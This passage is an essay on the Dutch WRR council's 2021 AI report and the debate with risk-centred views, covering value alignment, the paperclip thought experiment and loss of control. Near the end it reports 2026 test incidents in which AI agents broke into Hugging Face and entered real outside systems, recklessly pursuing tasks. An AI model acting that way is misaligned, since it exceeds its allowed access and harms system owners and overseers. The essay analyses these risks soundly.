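Like a list of values, a list of risky uses can become incomplete. The Dutch cabinet was pleased that the Commission could update the categories of high-risk systems. But the proposal classified systems by their intended purpose, and the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have no single purpose. Legislators added separate rules for these general-purpose models before adopting the Act in 2024.

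The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The adopted text set August 2026 for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these, partly because the technical standards, which the law relies on standards bodies to write, were not ready.

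### Rules that came after the deaths

One can read the history of the car much less favourably than the council does. Dutch road deaths peaked in 1972 at more than 3,200, before the country had a motorway speed limit or compulsory seatbelts. Sheikh and colleagues' description of regulation as "a learning process" leaves out the people who died while governments were learning.

Some of the delay was unavoidable, because nobody could require modern seatbelts before engineers had developed them. But a speed limit needs no invention, and Dutch towns did not get one until 1957. Everyone knew that cars killed people, so the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, ignorance of a technology's effects, explains little of the delay in road safety. The second half, the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established, explains more. By then the road network had been built, and an industry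 and millions of drivers had an interest in leaving things as they were.

The history of the car suggests that governments should not wait to address the known harms of AI, though there is a case for patience with effects that nobody can yet describe. Discrimination by algorithms was already well documented in 2021, and the Dutch government had seen how its own misuse of data could harm families.

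The council also wanted the government to start at once. Prins and colleagues wrote that the public interests at stake are too great for the legislature to wait, and the English edition says that unpredictability "cannot be used as an excuse to sit back". Yet Sheikh and colleagues also advise lawmakers to proceed cautiously at first, and consider many special rules for AI premature. The two positions are compatible because most of the council's immediate proposals (registers, a coordination centre and an agenda) were ways to learn faster. For the car, this would have meant recording and studying accidents from the first year, well before anyone could write a seatbelt law. This approach makes sense if the early accidents are small enough to learn from, but people who fear irreversible harm from AI do not assume they will be.

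## AI as the next case: the dispute with risk-centred views

A risk-centred view of AI starts from the harms AI could cause and sets policy by their likelihood and severity. The WRR started instead from how societies absorb technologies. It dealt with the most extreme of those harms under demystification, the first of its five tasks. Sheikh and colleagues argued that inflated hopes lead to disappointment and inflated fears to aversion, and that both make people ask the wrong questions. Two of the myths they wanted to correct were that AI would soon match people and that it could turn against them.

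### Human-level AI, as seen in 2021

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that equals people across the full range of intellectual tasks. In 2021 Sheikh and colleagues judged this goal "still far beyond our reach". They wrote that all existing AI was narrow, meaning that each system focused on specific tasks, and that getting closer to human ability would take further fundamental breakthroughs. They distrusted the public contests that made progress look faster than it was. IBM's Watson won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but nearly 95 per cent of its answers were the titles of Wikipedia pages. In 2017 a Texas cancer centre ended its partnership with the Watson project because some of the system's recommendations were "unsafe and incorrect".

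Sheikh and colleagues nevertheless wrote that we need to take the goal of AGI "very seriously indeed", siding with the computer scientist Stuart Russell against the AI researcher Andrew Ng. Ng had compared fears of superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that nobody is colonising Mars yet, whereas companies are already investing heavily in AGI. He also found it odd that people building a train bound for a cliff would tell the passengers not to worry because the fuel would run out first.

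The myth, then, was that human-level AI would come soon. That makes the council's position a judgement about timing, which is awkward because the council warns elsewhere in the report against definite scenarios and extrapolating from the past.

### Bad goals and bad intentions

Sheikh and colleagues traced the fear of malign AI to old stories about artificial life, such as *Frankenstein*, and objected that it gives machines human traits like jealousy and a lust for power. They quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker noted that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to seize our cattle. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, had said that the desire to take over the world is linked to testosterone, not intelligence. Sheikh and colleagues added that malign AI presupposes AGI, and they saw no current prospect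 of AGI.

They took seriously a different danger, that an AI system could be very good at achieving a bad goal that people gave it. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his family. One of Russell's examples is an algorithm that selects social media posts to maximise clicks. According to Russell, it made users' political views more extreme, because people with such views are easier to predict. Its designers might have expected it to find what users like instead. Researchers call the task of giving AI goals that match our own "value alignment".

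Sheikh and colleagues also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It may first wipe out humanity so that it can turn all matter into paper clips without resistance. This example fits badly with calling the fear of AI turning against people a myth. The machine needs no hatred or lust for power to turn against people, because they are in its way. Pinker and LeCun give good reasons to doubt that intelligence brings ambition, but they do not rule out that a system might seek control as a means to some dull assigned goal. The council and those who fear catastrophe therefore disagree less about what could happen than the word "myth" suggests.

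The Midas problem gets worse in Floridi's third-order technologies, where machines act on other machines with no person in between. A badly chosen goal does harm only through actions, and a person told to carry out an absurd action may notice and refuse. Machines that act on one another directly remove that check. Simple third-order technologies are old, since a steam engine's governor adjusted the engine's valve, but AI widens the range of decisions that machines can pass to one another. Sheikh and colleagues report Dutch studies of government decisions that emerge from several linked systems. Tracing how such a decision came about is possible in theory but virtually impossible in practice.

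### After ChatGPT

The English edition appeared two months after ChatGPT's release and kept the 2021 judgement on AGI. In an animation published the same month, the WRR (2023) still expected a major transition in society "during the coming decades".

Sheikh sounded more urgent by May 2023. In the VU Magazine interview *The West will have to run just to keep up with countries like China*, he said that many of the council's questions about control and coordination had "suddenly become very relevant", and that government was moving far too slowly. But he proposed the same remedies as the council: a public that can tell real from fake, and a choice of sectors in which the Netherlands would master AI. That October, the University of Twente's *Artificial intelligence beyond the hype* (2023) announced a lecture in which he would debunk "hypes and sci-fi scenarios". ChatGPT seems to have made him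 more impatient with the government without changing his view of which dangers should come first.

Other Dutch advisers were more reserved about the extreme scenarios. *Generatieve AI* (2023), by the Rathenau Instituut, which studies technology for parliament, reported that some experts thought computers could become powerful enough to threaten human survival, while others found this exaggerated or pointed to prejudice and incorrect output. *In de greep van AI* (2024), by HCSS, a security think tank in The Hague, called the worry about superintelligence not entirely unfounded in the long run, but for now mostly a distraction from many smaller risks that add up.

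### The case against the historical comparison

The Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam tries to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Its director, Otto Barten, wants a binding international treaty, which he explained in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). His proposal has a very different starting point from the council's algorithm registers and legislative agenda. People with such concerns object to this kind of framing, in which AI is one more technology for society to absorb, and not to the WRR's report in particular.

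One objection is that earlier technologies pursued no goals. A dynamo could fail or electrocute someone, but it did not look for a way around an obstacle. Russell's argument rests on this difference, and others add that developers cannot set the goals reliably. Linch (2026), in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, writes that people can only grow and shape AI systems, "and hope the shaping holds". Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, thinks developers will probably not solve these problems in time (*Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%*, 2026). The council had already accepted the premise by endorsing the King Midas problem. But none of its historical cases involves a technology that pursues goals, so they offer little guidance on governing one.

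A second objection to the comparison with the car is that a society can learn from accidents only if it survives them. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems as a risk. If that happened, people could no longer respond with safety laws, as they did when they required seatbelts in cars.

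Irreversibility alone does not set AI apart, though. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change "practically irreversible" if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources. They count electricity as an example, since removing it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. The objection therefore depends on AI causing harm that is both irreversible and disastrous the first time it happens. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, describes the resulting "evidence dilemma": early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that acting too late would do more harm.

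A third objection concerns speed. Unlike the dynamo, AI may increasingly do the research that improves it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told The Guardian that by 2030 humanity will have to decide whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI systems train themselves. He thought this could bring a beneficial "intelligence explosion" or be the moment people lose control. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the decisive step sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

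If they are right, the council's problem is more that governments will have little time to act before AI is entrenched than that embedding will be quick. The forecast is weakly supported, because its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence.

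Fast progress towards general ability would also make the history of work less reassuring. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, says that waves of automation have so far brought temporary shocks followed by more prosperity. But he thinks AGI is different because it automates "the person performing the task" and not just the task. Workers replaced by earlier machines could move to work that machines could not do, but under AGI much less of that work might remain.

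### Nuclear weapons and biology as precedents

Other critics would choose different precedents. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations, although few people regard nuclear technology as a general-purpose technology. Looking for precedents only among general-purpose technologies will therefore miss inventions that had an extreme effect on one important part of life. In an action plan for the American government, quoted by DailyAI, the consultancy Gladstone AI wrote that advanced AI could destabilise global security "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons". Its main concerns were the deliberate use of AI as a weapon and the accidental loss of control over an AGI.

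Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is a milder precedent. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some of these experiments. The following year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on rules for containing such work, before any known accident. Authorities later relaxed the rules when the hazards proved smaller than researchers had feared, and biotechnology flourished.

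Which precedent fits AI depends on the property being compared. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue in *AI is (not) the new* that loose analogies with steam, electricity or the printing press lead to "imprecise governance", because people design measures for the wrong property of the technology. Their subject is culture and knowledge, but their advice is also useful here. AI resembles electricity in how many uses it has and, if the warnings are right, nuclear weapons in how much damage a single failure or user could do.

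Both comparisons can hold for the same model, which makes AI hard to govern by either. A state can keep weapons-grade uranium out of schools and shops without losing much, but a general-purpose model is valuable largely because it is used everywhere. Strict containment would give up the benefits that the council hoped embedding would bring, while free circulation would spread whatever dangerous abilities the model has.

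### What the council's side can reply

The council replies that, historically, frightening images have often shaped policy. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, wanted people to associate his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current with death, so he campaigned for its use in the electric chair. Europe welcomed mobile phones but rejected genetically modified organisms, which spread at about the same time and which opponents had named "Frankenfoods". Sheikh and colleagues think such episodes can deprive a society of a technology's benefits.

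The examples are better evidence that fear influences policy than that it misleads. Alternating current can kill, even if Edison had commercial reasons for saying so. Fear of nuclear power grew after real disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Sheikh and colleagues expressly decline to say that countries should use more nuclear power. They also observe that public distrust sometimes arises because people think the authorities are doing too little to keep them safe. That would give governments a reason to take the extreme risks seriously in public.

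A more pressing reply is that speculation draws attention away from present abuses. Sheikh and colleagues compare it to the long debate over whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, which went on while simpler driver-assistance systems were already involved in deaths and injuries. The Dutch researcher Roel Dobbe directed the same criticism at Hinton in Computable. When Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Dobbe recalled that he had not spoken up for Timnit Gebru, a colleague who lost her job there after raising concerns about large AI models. Dobbe also objected that Hinton had since called such concerns less existential than his own worries about superintelligence.

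Dobbe's complaint about whose warnings get a hearing is fair, but whether one fear displaces another is an empirical question. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern. Parliamentary time and research money are scarcer than concern, so attention to catastrophic risks may still divert them from immediate harms.

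Resilience is the reply that follows most naturally from the council's own argument. If nobody can foresee what a system technology will do, it makes sense to strengthen a society's general ability to absorb shocks. Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and in 2023 Sheikh, too, asked for "a resilient populace". A hospital that can work without its computers is better prepared for a criminal, a faulty update or a misbehaving AI agent, without its managers having to predict which will come.

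Resilience is a weak answer to the two hardest objections, however. It helps only while people can still respond, so it gives little protection against an irreversible loss of control. It also takes time to build, and the council expects social processes to be slow. The slower they are, the less a country can rely on becoming resilient before AI becomes much more capable.

### What 2026 changed

Some of the 2021 statements no longer hold. The leading models of 2026 are not narrow in the council's sense, since people use the same model to write letters, produce software and do research mathematics. In July, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample to the long-standing Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, found with Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted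 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. According to the Rathenau Instituut's *AI in de wetenschap 5* (2026), for which researchers interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists, even the theoretical sciences seem to be "turned on their head".

These results do not amount to AGI. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. But a government can no longer plan as if human-level AI were far beyond reach. For the same reason, the council's argument that malign AI would require a still-distant AGI is now much weaker. The council was not alone in misjudging the pace of progress. The Dutch AI researcher Frank van Harmelen says in VU Amsterdam's *The Open AI party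 is over, for now* (2025) that he gave up forecasting on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT appeared.

Other parts of the council's case do not depend on when AGI arrives. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and desire, the King Midas problem, and the advice to ask what a system does before attributing feelings to it all apply to very capable systems as well as weak ones.

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models entered real outside systems in four incidents. In an open letter to the weekly Vrij Nederland that September, eleven Dutch academics, writers and engineers objected to how a television commentator had presented the OpenAI case. They wrote that a break-in with the help of language models was serious but did not show an independent being trying to escape. They asked whether the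 models had really escaped or whether OpenAI had lacked good monitoring tools. They also pointed out that agents depend on ordinary network connections, which people can inspect and close.

The companies' critics and Anthropic can agree on much of this. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. This is the King Midas problem in machines that could act directly on other machines. The signatories are right that the incidents do not support stories about malice, but their reassurance that people can close a connection assumes that someone notices in time.

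The incidents are encouraging in one way for the council's method of learning from small accidents, because people stopped them and could study what had gone wrong. But they happened in the developers' own tests, before any hospital, ministry or school had used the systems, so a Dutch register of the algorithms that public bodies use would not have recorded them. The council studied what happens when a technology leaves the laboratory and enters society, whereas these models reached other people's computers during testing.
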